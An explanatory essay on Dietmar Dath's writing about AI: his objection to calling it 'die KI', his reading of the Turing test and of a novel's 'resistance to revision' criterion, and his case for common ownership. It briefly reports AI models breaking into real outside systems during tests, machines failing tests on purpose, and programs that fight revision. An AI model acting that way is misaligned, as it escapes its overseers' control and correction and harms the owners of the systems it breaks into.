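# Dietmar Dath's journalism on artificial intelligence and generative AI

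## Who is Dietmar Dath, and where has he written about AI?

Dietmar Dath (born 1970) is a German novelist, critic, translator and journalist. He writes science fiction and has worked for much of this century for the arts pages of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a large national daily. In 2024, he published two essays on artificial intelligence (AI), one in a socialist magazine and one in a science fiction yearbook.

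Dath grew up in Schopfheim, a small town in the far south-west of Germany, and studied German literature and physics at the University of Freiburg. He has published journalism since 1990, some of it under pseudonyms such as David Dalek and Dagmar Dath. He was chief editor of the pop music magazine Spex from 1998 to 2000. Vedder (2024), in *Dietmar Dath*, an entry in a standard lexicon of contemporary German literature, says he stayed until 2009, but that can hardly be right, since Vedder also says he worked as an editor at the FAZ from 2001. That year Dath also published *Phonon*, a novel that Vedder thinks can be read as a veiled account of his job at Spex.

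He left the FAZ in 2007, spent a few years writing novels, plays and poetry, and returned in September 2011 as a full-time arts editor and film critic. The paper's staff page still listed him ten years later. He won the Kurd Laßwitz Award, a German science fiction prize, in 2009 and 2013, the Siegfried Kracauer Prize for film criticism in 2020, and the Alfred Kerr Prize for literary criticism in February 2026.

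Dath's journalism covers a wide range of subjects. *Heute keine Konferenz* ("No Conference Today", 2007) collects his newspaper pieces on heavy metal, drug policy, the criticism of science, Marx and Madonna. Nearly twenty years later, the University of Mainz invited him to read from his fiction, and its announcement, *Lesung und Gespräch*, has a similarly varied list, with superheroes, genetic engineering, zombies and the relation between people and machines.

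Dath was writing about computers long before ChatGPT. During his first period at the FAZ, he published *Schöner rechnen* (2002), a book on the future of computers, and *Höhenrausch* (2003), which presents twentieth-century mathematics through twenty of its minds. *Maschinenwinter*, a polemic on knowledge, technology and socialism, followed in 2008. In 2015 he and Thomas Gebel made a radio documentary for the Berlin broadcaster RBB about a computer revolution that was cut short. Its title puns on the official name of East Germany. In 2018 he received the Günther Anders Prize, named after the Austrian philosopher who argued that people had fallen behind the machines they build, and published a text on why Anders still matters.

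According to Vedder, Dath quotes his journalism in his novels, copies parts of it into them and returns to its themes. *Waffenwetter* (2007), for example, grew out of his report on HAARP, a research station in Alaska. In the novel, an old communist believes that the station's radio waves are meant to manipulate human brains. This belief should not be mistaken for something Dath found as a reporter, and the same caution applies to what characters in his novels believe about thinking machines.

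### A Marxist in the feuilleton

The feuilleton is the arts and ideas section of a German newspaper. It carries reviews of books, films and concerts, but also long signed essays on politics, history and science that English-language readers would expect on an opinion page or in a magazine. A film critic can therefore write about computer science in the same section.

Much of Germany's first argument about chatbots also took place in the feuilleton. In June 2023 the political monthly *Blätter* (2023) described an enormous hype around ChatGPT, with the feuilleton and others comparing it to the printing press, electricity and even the taming of fire. The same article also made strong claims for the new systems, crediting them with writing newspaper articles in seconds, with hardly a trace of their artificial origin, and with passing the entrance procedures of elite universities.

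The FAZ is a conservative-liberal paper, which roughly means that it favours a market economy and is wary of radical change. Dath, by contrast, answered "Yes, absolutely" when Philipp Oehmke of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* asked him in January 2009 whether he wanted to abolish capitalism entirely, and he named socialism as the replacement. Vedder finds a fundamentally anti-liberal attitude in Dath's work, most plainly in the demand for an end to private property. The FAZ rehired him full time less than three years after the interview.

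A feuilleton essay is signed and presents its author's views, not the paper's, and because the section depends on argument, it has some use for a contributor who disagrees with the business pages. Dath's articles in the FAZ are therefore not evidence of what the paper's position on technology is. His job there doesn't make him a moderate either, since he has continued to publish in the left-wing press.

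Dath is also a Marxist who values science. Vedder reports that he regards himself as a rationalist and a defender of the Enlightenment, and that his books from about 2005 on try to popularise Marxist-Leninist ideas by joining them to modern natural science. He has argued for a society that organises production democratically, keeps the division of labour and uses the most advanced technology available. It would therefore be odd to expect him to be hostile to machines.

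### Generative AI and language models

Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, images, sound or video from patterns in training data. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a language model, a type of generative AI trained to predict text.

A thought experiment in the FAZ, in an essay by other hands than Dath's, makes the principle clear. Imagine an infinite collection of plausible texts, and a long strip of paper with a few words on it. A device scans the strip, picks at random one of the places in the collection where exactly those words occur in that order, reads off the next word there and prints it on the strip. Then the device scans the strip again, which is now one word longer. However long this goes on, the words on the strip remain a possible text, because the whole sequence always occurs somewhere in the collection. The FAZ essay's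 name for this is a perfect language model, and it places the idea in the tradition of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who introduced the statistical modelling of language in 1948. (Dath had dedicated a novel, *Skye Boat Song*, to Shannon in 2000.)

Developers have a very large but finite collection of texts, and most sentences that a user might type do not occur in it, so the system cannot simply look up which word comes next. Training instead adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until the system gives a high probability to the words that actually come next in the collected texts. The finished model can then compute probabilities for a sentence that no one has written before. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and they can connect it to other software so that it can carry out tasks.

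The word "AI" covers a good deal more than this. Judith and Christian Vogt, two science fiction writers, complain about exactly that in their contribution to the yearbook edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz (2024), *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024*. For the Vogts "AI" is today mainly a marketing term, and they sort what it refers to under three headings:

- **Decision algorithms** follow fixed if-then rules, like those that steer an opponent in a computer game. The programmer took the decision long before the game began.
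- **General AI** would solve problems in any field, as a person can. Most of the AI in science fiction is of this type.
- **Generative AI** works by probabilities and not by fixed rules, and depends on enormous collections of texts or pictures, which developers have often used without the consent of the people who made them.

The Vogts add that generative AI simply recombines existing material. This is a useful warning against treating the machine as an expert, but it is too simple as a description, because a model that only rearranged stored passages could not respond to a sentence it had no passage for. Their point about the word "AI" is stronger, since a reader of novels and a buyer of software can both use it and mean quite different things. Dath's two essays of 2024 both start from language.

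### The texts on AI

Dath wrote both essays as longer pieces, not newspaper articles, for readers who had already chosen the subject, or at least the politics. A newspaper critic mostly writes quickly, to a fixed length, and in response to events such as a film opening or a product release. The essays are therefore good evidence of Dath's general view of AI, but poor evidence of how he judged particular events, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, the rise of Chinese models or the use of AI in mathematics.

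The magazine essay, "Wer ›die KI‹ sagt, ist schon reingefallen" ("Anyone who says 'the AI' has already been taken in"), is about the everyday German expression for the technology, "die KI", a feminine noun with a definite article. The bibliography of *Mythos der Maschine?* lists it as nine pages in issue 17 of the German *Jacobin*, sister of the American socialist magazine.

*Mythos der Maschine?* ("Myth of the Machine?"), an editorial in the German critical social science journal PROKLA, quotes the title sentence of Dath's essay, which also appears on the essay's second-to-last page. The editors were introducing a discussion of AI at a time when, in their view, public debate swung between treating it as a danger to humanity and as a cure for the world's ills. They use Dath's sentence as an example of the difficulties that begin with the concept itself. The other works in their bibliography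 are mostly academic, with research on Amazon's warehouses, the environmental damage caused by supply chains, and AI and work. The editors also cite an October 2024 article, not by Dath, from the FAZ's digital business coverage. Its headline translates as "The jobs that are hit by the AI", and the German original uses the expression Dath had warned against, "the AI" with the definite article.

The yearbook essay appeared in September 2024 in the same volume as the Vogts' piece. Its rhyming title is "Es schreibt und spricht. Hat's ein Gesicht?" ("It writes and speaks. Does it have a face?"). Dath wrote it for the volume's main theme, AI, which fifteen contributions address. Wylutzki and Kettlitz write in the foreword that people now meet AI, or what goes by that name, in logistics, medicine, law, the sorting of job applications, journalism and social media, and they ask whether programs such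 as ChatGPT will replace the people who make books. Lena Richter examines how generative AI is affecting the book trade, Hans Esselborn discusses consciousness and world domination in novels about AI, and Karlheinz Steinmüller reports on his own experiences with the technology. Dath's piece, the second in the volume and about eight pages long, has a more abstract subject, which he describes in the subtitle as a "problem triangle" of language, text and thinking in science fiction.

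A third text is more literature than journalism. The anthology *Schreiben nach KI* ("Writing after AI"), published by Matthes & Seitz Berlin, collects work by poets, novelists and theorists. One contribution lists the poet Monika Rinck and ChatGPT as joint authors. Dath contributes a single page, whose title, "Für Kerven Tau", reads like a dedication. The next piece, by Florian Cramer, runs to more than twenty pages and directly addresses the automated arts.

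Dath has also discussed his politics and the future in two books of conversations, *Alles fragen, nichts fürchten* ("Ask Everything, Fear Nothing", 2011), with Martin Hatzius, and *Zahlen sind Waffen* ("Numbers Are Weapons", 2021). Both came out before ChatGPT, so they are useful as background to the essays of 2024 but not as evidence of what he thinks of the chatbots. He has kept up his connection with *Jacobin* since then. In August 2026 the magazine published Dath (2026), *Dumm dank Dimitroff?*, which discusses whether the official antifascism of East Germany, now dismissed by many as dogmatic theatre, still holds lessons for the present. It has nothing to do with computers.

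## What does Dath think machine intelligence is, and what does he call hype?

In his *Jacobin* essay, Dath says that people who say "the AI" have already been taken in, because the phrase sounds, grammatical gender included, as though it were about a new colleague (*Kollegin*, the German word for a female colleague). *Mythos der Maschine?* quotes this explanation.

The argument starts with the singular "die KI", which suggests that there is one AI, although many companies sell many different programs under that name. The noun *Intelligenz* also names something people have. Because it is feminine, German speakers refer back to it as *sie*, which also means "she". When they say that *sie* writes essays, makes mistakes or may soon want your job, the listener already imagines a person, before anyone has said anything about the technology that the listener could check.

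The word "colleague" also matters, because a firm buys a machine but hires a colleague, who has interests of her own and can take the blame. The FAZ headline about the jobs that "the AI" hits shows how easy it is to leave out the employers, who decide whether to replace anyone.

As a claim about language, this is overstated. Germans also say "die Chemie" for chemistry and "die Gabel" for a fork, and nobody thinks of either as a person. English speakers say "AI" with no article and no gender, and they humanise it just as readily. In 2020 a headline in the *Guardian* credited a whole article to "a robot", which hid the people involved as well as "die KI" could have done. Bajohr and Cotten explain in *Schreiben nach KI*, the anthology that includes "Für Kerven Tau", that the newspaper wrote the prompts, a computer science student typed them into OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, and the editors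 stitched together the best parts of eight results.

Dath's sentence works better as a warning about a habit than as a rule of grammar, because not everyone who uses the phrase is fooled by it. *Mythos der Maschine?* uses the noun with its article one page before it quotes Dath's warning. So does the headline of Schütt (2026), *Rüdiger Safranski erklärt, wie wir die KI vermenschlichen*, an article about a philosopher's complaint that people humanise AI and devalue themselves in the process.

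The habit is real. The Vogts, in the yearbook edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz, recall a short film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944, in which a few geometric shapes move around. Viewers saw chases, fights and love stories. People who see a love story in moving triangles will easily take a program that answers in polite sentences for a colleague. The Vogts also point out that companies have given assistants such as Siri and Alexa female voices, which make them seem helpful and subordinate. Because companies chose the gender of these assistants, the feminine form of Dath's *Kollegin* is not just a matter of German grammar.

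Bajohr and Cotten report that in January 2023 a nursing journal published the first peer-reviewed article to list ChatGPT as a co-author. A month later the journal withdrew the credit, on the grounds that ChatGPT had contributed substantially but was not an author. One can accept that decision without thinking less of the program's contribution.

### Collective work

After the quotation from Dath, *Mythos der Maschine?* says that it makes sense to think of AI as the result of collective work and not to turn it into a subject. This idea certainly fits Dath's politics, and the verb is in the subjunctive that German writers use to report someone else's view, so it is most naturally read as his. But unlike the sentences before it, this one has no quotation marks or page number, so the wording may well belong to the people summarising him.

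The article then turns to Matteo Pasquinelli, an Italian philosopher of technology with a much more developed theory. He regards the humanising of AI as a typical effect of ideology, reinforced by stories about a coming "superintelligence". In his account, the "inner code" of AI is the intelligence of labour, the procedures that people have worked out together for solving problems, rather than an imitation of the biological brain.

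The argument is roughly that people who face the same problem again and again settle into a routine. The routine leaves a pattern, in written rules or in the records of what they did, and engineers then build a machine that reproduces the pattern. A translation program, for example, depends on a vast number of sentences that human translators have already translated. Pasquinelli begins with work because, as he explains in his own article in the same issue of the journal, he wants to know why a technology takes one form and not another, and not just to describe its effects on society afterwards.

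People also work on the systems directly. *Mythos der Maschine?* describes three kinds of "microwork": preparing the training data, monitoring and correcting a system while it carries out a task, and checking the quality of the results. The workers, many of them in poorer countries, may spend hours sorting possible pornography or describing photographs of traffic. The pay is bad, and users rarely know the workers exist.

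All this supports the idea that AI is a collective product, but it doesn't show how capable the systems are. A mathematician also owes nearly everything she knows to other people's work, and she can still prove something new. Pasquinelli's theory of ideology shouldn't be attributed to Dath either, since the link between the two men comes from PROKLA.

### Taken in by what?

*Mythos der Maschine?* often uses the word "hype", and gives a good example of it. The start-up Banjo sold the US state of Utah crime-prediction software for $20.7 million. Banjo had advertised the software as AI, but it contained none. The article also compares the stock market's enthusiasm with the dotcom bubble of the early 2000s.

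Utah was wrong about what it had bought, whereas Dath's complaint is about people being wrong about who is acting. Someone who says "the AI" may be right about everything a product can do and still be misled in this way. On this view, a company can mislead the public even with a product that works.

It also means that his objection applies to fears as much as to promises. *Technologische Heilsversprechen* (Sachenbacher, 2026), an essay in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, describes the two extremes as a utopia in which nobody needs to work and a dystopia in which human beings are obsolete. Anyone who tells either story in terms of "the AI" treats it as the main actor and says much less about the people who build it, buy it and decide what to do with it.

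### A waitress with a brain the size of a planet

The yearbook essay approaches the same temptation through science fiction. It opens with a restaurant scene from Lyda Morehouse's novel *Welcome to Boy.net* (April 2024), in which a machine called Margie waits at tables and complains that the job is a waste of her planet-sized brain. Hawk, a bounty hunter and one of the book's two heroines, recognises the joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where it belongs to Marvin, a depressed robot. Margie may be claiming to be conscious, but Hawk thinks this is impossible. As far as she knows, the engineers of her time have made nothing cleverer than dolls that fake emotions well enough to satisfy their users.

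The law is on her side. In the novel, a conference on the moon has fixed a definition of true intelligence in order to replace the test that the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's "imitation game", a person exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to find out whether it is a human being or a machine. If the person can't tell, Dath explains, we may say of the machine that it thinks. (Turing was more careful, and offered the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think.)

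Dath admires Turing's imitation game as science fiction but distrusts it as a test. He writes that its most awkward implication is that whoever lies as well as we do also thinks as we do. He is right that the game rewards deception. In Turing's sample conversation, the hidden player spends half a minute on an addition and then gets it wrong. Dath cites the novelist Ian McDonald's observation that a machine clever enough to pass the test could also fail it on purpose.

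Dath's main objection to Turing's game, which he credits to Morehouse, is that its judges are human, and humans project life onto the things around them. Someone only has to paint a human face on a fetish, Dath writes, and we think we can feel it breathe. This must be the face in his title, which uses the neuter pronoun *es*. If the judges can't help seeing faces, we may learn more about them than about the machine when it passes.

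The moon conference therefore demands "a program that could resist revision". According to the conference, if an engineer can change a few settings in the code and get a different personality, the old one was never real. Dath applies this to today's chatbots. The engineer might change the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into the choice of the next word, or the weights, which are the strengths of the connections in the network. If the program then behaves differently, it doesn't feel different, because it never felt anything.

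Dath presents "nobody home" as the conference's ruling on ChatGPT, not as his own verdict, and he calls Hawk, who believes it, somewhat smug. He has good reason not to endorse it, because the criterion is not a good one. A stroke or a drug can change a person's character, and nobody concludes that the earlier character was unreal. Some computer viruses, on the other hand, are very good at resisting removal.

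Dath keeps the novel's idea of looking inside the machine. "Computer programs are texts," he writes, and he uses this to distinguish language, text and thought, the three terms in his subtitle. The machine produces language for us, and its fluent answers show only that it can produce fluent answers. The program behind them is a text, which people can write, read, translate and sometimes interpret. Neither the conversation nor the existence of the code can show whether any thought is involved.

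"Text" is a slightly strained word for this. Programmers write the software that trains and runs a language model, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read. Dath partly admits the problem when he says that writing and reading code are increasingly metaphors, since people don't always take part. He also discusses "explainable artificial intelligence", a young field whose researchers trace, among other things, how an input passes through the layers of a network. He argues that without such research we won't know whether the systems we have made can understand anything, and soon we will hardly understand what they are doing.

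That "whether" is the closest Dath comes to a position on machine minds, and it leaves the question open. His vocabulary is more definite. He writes of "AI devices" and of "systems" that we have created, plural terms that make the technology much harder to mistake for a colleague.

### The test of mathematics

A misleading name does not show what a system can do, and writers trying to counter AI hype have sometimes underestimated AI. In PROKLA's *Editorial* (2024), the editors wondered whether the AI myth was already fading. Bajohr and Cotten suggested in 2025, after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, that AI development might have reached a plateau. Both pieces appeared before AI's mathematical results of 2026, which pointed the other way.

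In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only a little faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+ε) for every ε greater than zero once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Drösser (2026), in *Hier kommt die Beweis-Maschine*, recalled that people had long said language models were weak at mathematics. That same month Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, a system of AI agents that had solved nine other problems from Erdős's long list.

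Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) assessed that work for a German press service in *KI in der Mathematik* when it appeared in the journal *Science* in October. They saw clear progress but said the systems could not so far replace human mathematicians. Less than a month later, Aigner (2026) wrote in *Die unerträgliche Leichtigkeit der Mathematik* of creative new solutions that would have made a human mathematician a superstar overnight. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also produced with AI.

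These results count strongly against some of the claims that appeared alongside Dath's. The Vogts wrote in Wylutzki and Kettlitz that generative AI, because of the way it works, can create nothing extraordinary. *Mythos der Maschine?* took up the description of chatbots as "stochastic parrots", which string words together without reference to meaning. A system that only did this should not be able to overturn a conjecture that had stood for eighty years.

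Dath's argument still holds because it was narrower. He objected to treating the machine as somebody, and neither the sentence about "die KI" nor his discussion of Turing sets a limit on what it can do. He wrote the essays too early to respond to the mathematics of 2026, but he was well placed to do so. In May 2021 he wrote in the FAZ's feuilleton about modal homotopy type theory, a new kind of logic that the philosopher David Corfield recommends to his colleagues. In type theory, a proposition is a "type" and a proof is an object of that type, so a computer can check the proof by checking that the object has the right type. A proof is then a kind of program and, in Dath's later terms, a text.

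A proof is almost the opposite of Turing's game because readers can judge it without caring who wrote it. In the game, the judge has only an impression to go on, so a charming machine has an advantage. The OpenAI result is therefore excellent evidence of ability, but it doesn't help answer whether the machine has a mind.

Someone who believes in machine minds could fairly object that Dath rejects both conversation and original mathematics as evidence of thought without saying what would count. The one alternative he discusses at length, Morehouse's resistance test, doesn't work. Dath has a good argument against a common mistake, but not yet a theory of machine intelligence.

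Later events have supported his other worry, about our own understanding. In *Schöne neue Mathematik-Welt*, Bischoff complained in October 2026 that OpenAI had overrun mathematicians with hundreds of AI proofs, and called the proofs worthless until someone understood them. After the Riemann proof, *KI löst „heiligen Gral“ der Mathematik* (Lang Fuentes, 2026) asked what use a proof is if nobody understands it, and called the race between AI and human thought a wrong turning. "Worthless" goes too far, since a correct disproof at least saves people from spending another eighty years trying to prove something false. But mathematicians also want to know why a statement is true or false, and for that they still have to read the proof.

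## Who does Dath think should own AI, and which political uses does he criticise?

Dath thinks that the people who depend on machines should own them in common and decide democratically what to use them for. He argued this in 2008 about factory robots and office computers. Some parts of the argument apply to language models much better than others.

### Icicles on the robot arms

In *Maschinenwinter*, Dath (2008) writes that the people he calls the "new right-wing Darwinists" tell others that society has no use for anyone who contributes too little, as though producers could barely feed themselves. He objects that people built machines to end scarcity, and that someone who works with them makes far more than one person could use. He asks whether the machines have got stuck, with icicles hanging from the robot arms.

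They haven't, and as evidence he offers Frankfurt, a rich city where only half of the inhabitants still do regular paid work. He attributes this, roughly speaking, to the machines. This is poor evidence, because about half of the whole German population had a job at the time, as one would expect in a country with plenty of children and pensioners, and the number of people in work rose by several million over the next decade.

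Dath's argument about ownership doesn't depend on permanent mass unemployment. The French economist Daniel Cohen had pointed out that automation need not destroy jobs, and that in Europe after 1945 it led to full employment. Dath accepts this history but replies that machines don't hire or fire anybody. He argues that their owners can hire everyone on the street when a factory modernises, and can just as easily get rid of them again to frighten the remaining staff and push down wages.

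He adds in brackets that owners may *have* to cut wages to stay profitable. This point is important because, if competition forces the decision, a kinder owner would soon have to do the same or go out of business, so appealing to an employer's conscience would achieve little. Dath sees the same mechanism in the distribution of goods. When people can get what they need only if an owner profits, there can be a surplus while some people go without, and Dath says the surplus turns into its opposite, poverty.

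Dath harshly criticises a society that puts shock-absorbing computers into top athletes' running shoes but refuses to help old women with brittle bones pay for a safe wheelchair. He says he objects to such arrangements because they are irrational and therefore can't work, not on moral grounds. That conclusion is hasty even by his own account, because a few pages later he compares the present with the early Middle Ages, when a crisis in farming produced feudalism, and concedes that feudalism was stable enough to last a very long time.

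Alexander von Schwerin's review, *Rezension* (2009), in the Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, a German magazine on genetic engineering and its politics, identifies Dath's remedy as "democratic planning" of society, including science and technology. Dath defends planning by arguing that it already happens. He writes that people who manage to survive while capitalists plan for them might as well take control themselves. He also refuses to support any anti-capitalism that longs for the village community or for the time before the modern division of labour.

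Dath is less clear about how people are to take control. He writes at the start that a new organised form of resistance "will have to be found", and that nobody working alone can make binding political decisions. The chapter headings are bolder. One is on socialising interest, and the last is "Umsturz" ("Overthrow"). Von Schwerin still thought that Dath had failed to show how anyone might make history with technology, which the publisher had promised on the cover.

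### A factory made of texts

Dath published all this fourteen years before ChatGPT, so applying it to generative AI is an inference from his principles, not a programme he has announced. The inference is easiest with data centres, which are means of production in the old sense of buildings full of expensive machines, and which a novelist can't own the way she can own a typewriter. According to a newspaper estimate in *Mythos der Maschine?*, AI data centres needed 4.5 gigawatts in 2024 and would need almost 19 by 2028, equal to the capacity of 14 nuclear power stations.

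Some companies let anyone download a finished model, which weakens the comparison with a factory, since steel companies don't give their customers free steelworks. But a large model is of little use to someone who can't pay for the computers to run it, and the company still decides how to train the next one.

Training data is a more awkward case. In *Maschinenwinter*, Dath distinguishes between people who use their wealth to make more wealth and people who have, at best, a little property for their own use. A reader's copy of a novel is property for use, but a company that trains a model on the same novel, along with millions of other texts, uses it to build a machine that produces text for sale. The reader's copy is unchanged, but the work now has an economic function that neither its author nor its readers agreed to.

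Copyright is the obvious defence, though a slightly odd one for an opponent of private property. *Maschinenwinter* carries the standard notice that forbids processing the text with electronic systems without the publisher's written permission. A licence fee would pay the novelist, which matters, but the company would still own the model. Common ownership would change who owns the model but would not by itself pay the novelist. The Vogts, who object to training without consent, might object just as much if a ministry took their work.

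Taken literally, Dath's claim about hiring and firing has aged badly, since employers now use software for both. *Mythos der Maschine?* describes "algorithmic management", in which programs assign tasks, monitor staff and help to decide who gets or loses a job. It began with gig work such as food delivery and has spread to many other industries. Dath's claim is more useful as a claim about responsibility than it was in 2008, because a worker who loses a job over a program's score still needs to know which employer chose the program, decided what it should measure and agreed to act on the result.

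The same PROKLA article includes a rival explanation from Aaron Benanav, a sociologist who studies automation. He also thinks people blame technology too readily for bad jobs, but he attributes them to a stagnant economy with too much industrial capacity and too little investment. If he is right, a change of owner wouldn't be enough to create good work. Dath would presumably answer that a democratic economy could share out the necessary work and shorten everybody's hours. According to the blurb of his book, every modernisation brings mass layoffs when it could bring shorter hours.

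In the yearbook edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz, the Vogts argue that under present conditions the labour of AI will mainly benefit the super-rich and push masses of people into insecurity. They ask who would then buy the goods that the robots make, and answer that growth would have destroyed itself. This is close to Dath's paradox of surplus and poverty. However, a market can also shrink to luxury goods, weapons and more data centres without collapsing.

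Socialists who write specifically about AI haven't got much further with the practical side. Rezgar Akrawi calls for collective ownership of AI, and of technology in general, in an essay published in German by LabourNet (2026), a left-wing site for trade unionists. He presents his ideas as a draft for discussion on the left, not as finished solutions. "Collective" could mean a state agency, a cooperative of data workers or a body elected by users, and these would want different things. Users might like a cheaper chatbot, for example, while the people who label its training data would like higher pay.

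### Cameras and the people behind them

Dath's clearest statement on a political use of technology concerns surveillance. In a passage from *Maschinenwinter* quoted by Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, he writes that people who don't want to be watched should make sure that nobody rules over them, rather than rail against chromosome tests and miniature digital cameras. He thinks only freedom can keep technical progress from turning into faster destruction and the loss of rights.

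He applies the same principle to artificial fertilisation, which he considers progress in so far as it gives women and men more control over their own reproduction, but not in so far as it helps someone control other people for profit or power. Dath therefore judges a technique by whose control it increases, so his verdict on the same technique can vary from place to place.

This is a sensible test, but the advice about cameras has a practical flaw. A government that can watch its opponents can more easily stop them from ending its rule, so people may have to resist the cameras before they can become free. Democratic planning makes this problem worse, because planners need to know what people do and want, and a database that met that need would also work well for surveillance.

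A German dispute of 2026 concerns the software that Palantir, an American data analysis company, and its competitors supply to security authorities. *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026), published on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, objects that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the democratically controlled state to private firms. Public ownership would address only the second shift. Citizens would still face the same police with the same software, which is why the article also demands clear red lines and independent checks.

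Propaganda fits Dath's approach better. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit*, the media theorist Stalder (2026) argues that AI is not taking over public debate, even though AI-made images are everywhere. He says that AI isn't autonomous and won't become so, and that people use it to push the debate in the direction they want. Dath argues in much the same way about the hiring and firing, and later about "die KI".

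There is no known article in which Dath himself judges an AI-made propaganda picture, an election campaign or a military use of AI. His principles suggest he would ask who paid for each and who gained power from it, but we can't infer from them which cases he finds most dangerous or whether he would ban anything.

### If the machine is the problem

The lawyer Engeler (2026) argues in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an essay for the left-wing daily *taz*, that some machines must be got rid of. He says AI is incompatible with emancipated and free societies, and that its makers intended it to be. He writes that left-wing movements should follow the example of the Luddites, organised workers in early nineteenth-century Britain who attacked the new weaving machines, and target AI in its physical and immaterial forms.

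In 2008, Dath's publisher played on *Maschinenstürmer* ("machine-stormer"), the German word for a Luddite, by asking how people might storm the machines to take possession of them. Engeler, who belongs broadly to the same political camp as Dath, would destroy the machines that Dath wants to seize.

Both can find support in the history of the Luddites. Engeler opens with a line from Brian Merchant, the author of a book on the Luddites, about destroying some machines so that they don't produce monsters. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites*, a commentary from an American think tank, draws on the same book to argue that the Luddites were skilled workers who didn't hate technology but objected to the factory owners who used it to extract wealth and concentrate power. Engeler's own description, that they protested against the *capitalist* use of new looms, is also compatible with using looms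 under better management.

Whether new owners would be enough depends on what "by design" means. It could mean that the people who commissioned AI wanted it to serve bad ends. Cory Doctorow, a Canadian-born writer on technology, argues this in a text published by Digitalcourage (2026), a German digital rights group. He calls a person helped by a machine a "centaur" and a person who serves a machine a "reverse centaur", such as a delivery driver who is needed only because the van can't carry a parcel to the door. He argues that many AI tools could turn people into centaurs, but that investors and developers deliberately aimed them at creating reverse centaurs.

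Dath could accept all of this. If tools turn out badly because of what their owners paid for, other owners could pay for different tools. Existing systems would not become harmless as soon as ownership changed, since a program built to speed up drivers would keep doing so until someone rebuilt it. But the new owners would be responsible for rebuilding it, which is a reason to change the ownership.

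"By design" could also mean that the technique itself favours domination, whoever owns it. McQuillan (2022), in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, comes close to this view. He argues that AI appeals to the state because it offers abstract generalisation and action on a large scale, the same principles that bureaucracy rests on. A system that sorts millions of benefit claims by a few measurable features treats people as cases, even if a socialist ministry runs it. If McQuillan is right, nationalising AI could give it to the institution most drawn to it.

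To answer this, Dath would need more than a change of owner. Drawing on his remarks on fertilisation, he can ask whether each system increases people's control over their own lives or someone else's control over them, and agree to scrap those that do only the latter. A program that ranks citizens by how suspicious they look might well fail this test, while one that translates a letter from the tax office for someone who can't read German should pass. The translation program counts against Engeler's claim about AI as a whole. So does the 2026 disproof of a conjecture about points in a plane, since it is hard to see how an unfree society benefits from it.

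However, the same model can translate letters and sort suspects, so judging a model by its uses doesn't settle who may have it. Von Schwerin had already noticed that Dath was more comfortable with some technologies than with others. In the Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, he accuses Dath of treating technology as innocent, and finds it telling that a polemic on nearly everything leaves out nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Pollen from such crops spreads regardless of who owns the field, and von Schwerin writes that the problems with them would be no smaller in an association of free people.

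### Owners who don't get what they want

In *Maschinenwinter*, Dath assumes that machines do what their owners want, even if those owners are greedy or short-sighted. Recent AI systems are less dependable. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real.

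A workers' cooperative with the same models and the same faulty connection would have had the same break-ins. The owners' intentions, which explain much in *Maschinenwinter*, explain very little about these break-ins. Stalder's assurance that AI isn't autonomous doesn't help much either, because a system can do something nobody asked for without having political aims of its own.

The Vogts make this point with a well-known thought experiment in the yearbook edited by Wylutzki and Kettlitz. Someone asks a very capable AI to make as many paper clips as possible but forgets to set limits, and the AI starts turning the planet's resources into paper clips. It isn't malicious and doesn't want power for its own sake. It was given a badly worded task, and a democratic assembly could make the same mistake.

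A defender of Dath could reply that competition makes such mistakes more likely. Companies competing for customers have a reason to test less and release sooner, while a public owner could take its time. This reply has some force, but only if the public owner has no rivals. The Vogts worry that one great power might use every available means to stop another from developing general AI, and states in that position would hardly be more patient than companies.

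In his own contribution to the yearbook, Dath touches on loss of control only through Morehouse's resistance test, which a program passes if it "could actively fight for itself". He discusses this as a test of whether a program has a mind, but engineers who took it as a goal would be building something whose errors they couldn't correct.

His worry that people may soon hardly understand what their systems are doing is more relevant to ownership, although he raises it when discussing machine thought. Citizens can vote on what a public AI should do, but their vote means little unless somebody can check that the AI is doing it. Democratic planning would therefore need the research on explainable AI that he calls for, and people outside the operating agency who can carry it out.

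Morehouse's test would raise a different problem for *Maschinenwinter*. Common ownership is a good answer to who should own the machines only as long as the machines are things. If a program turned out to be somebody, common ownership would still leave it as property, with more owners than before. The Vogts point out that the word "robot" comes from a Slavic word for forced labour.
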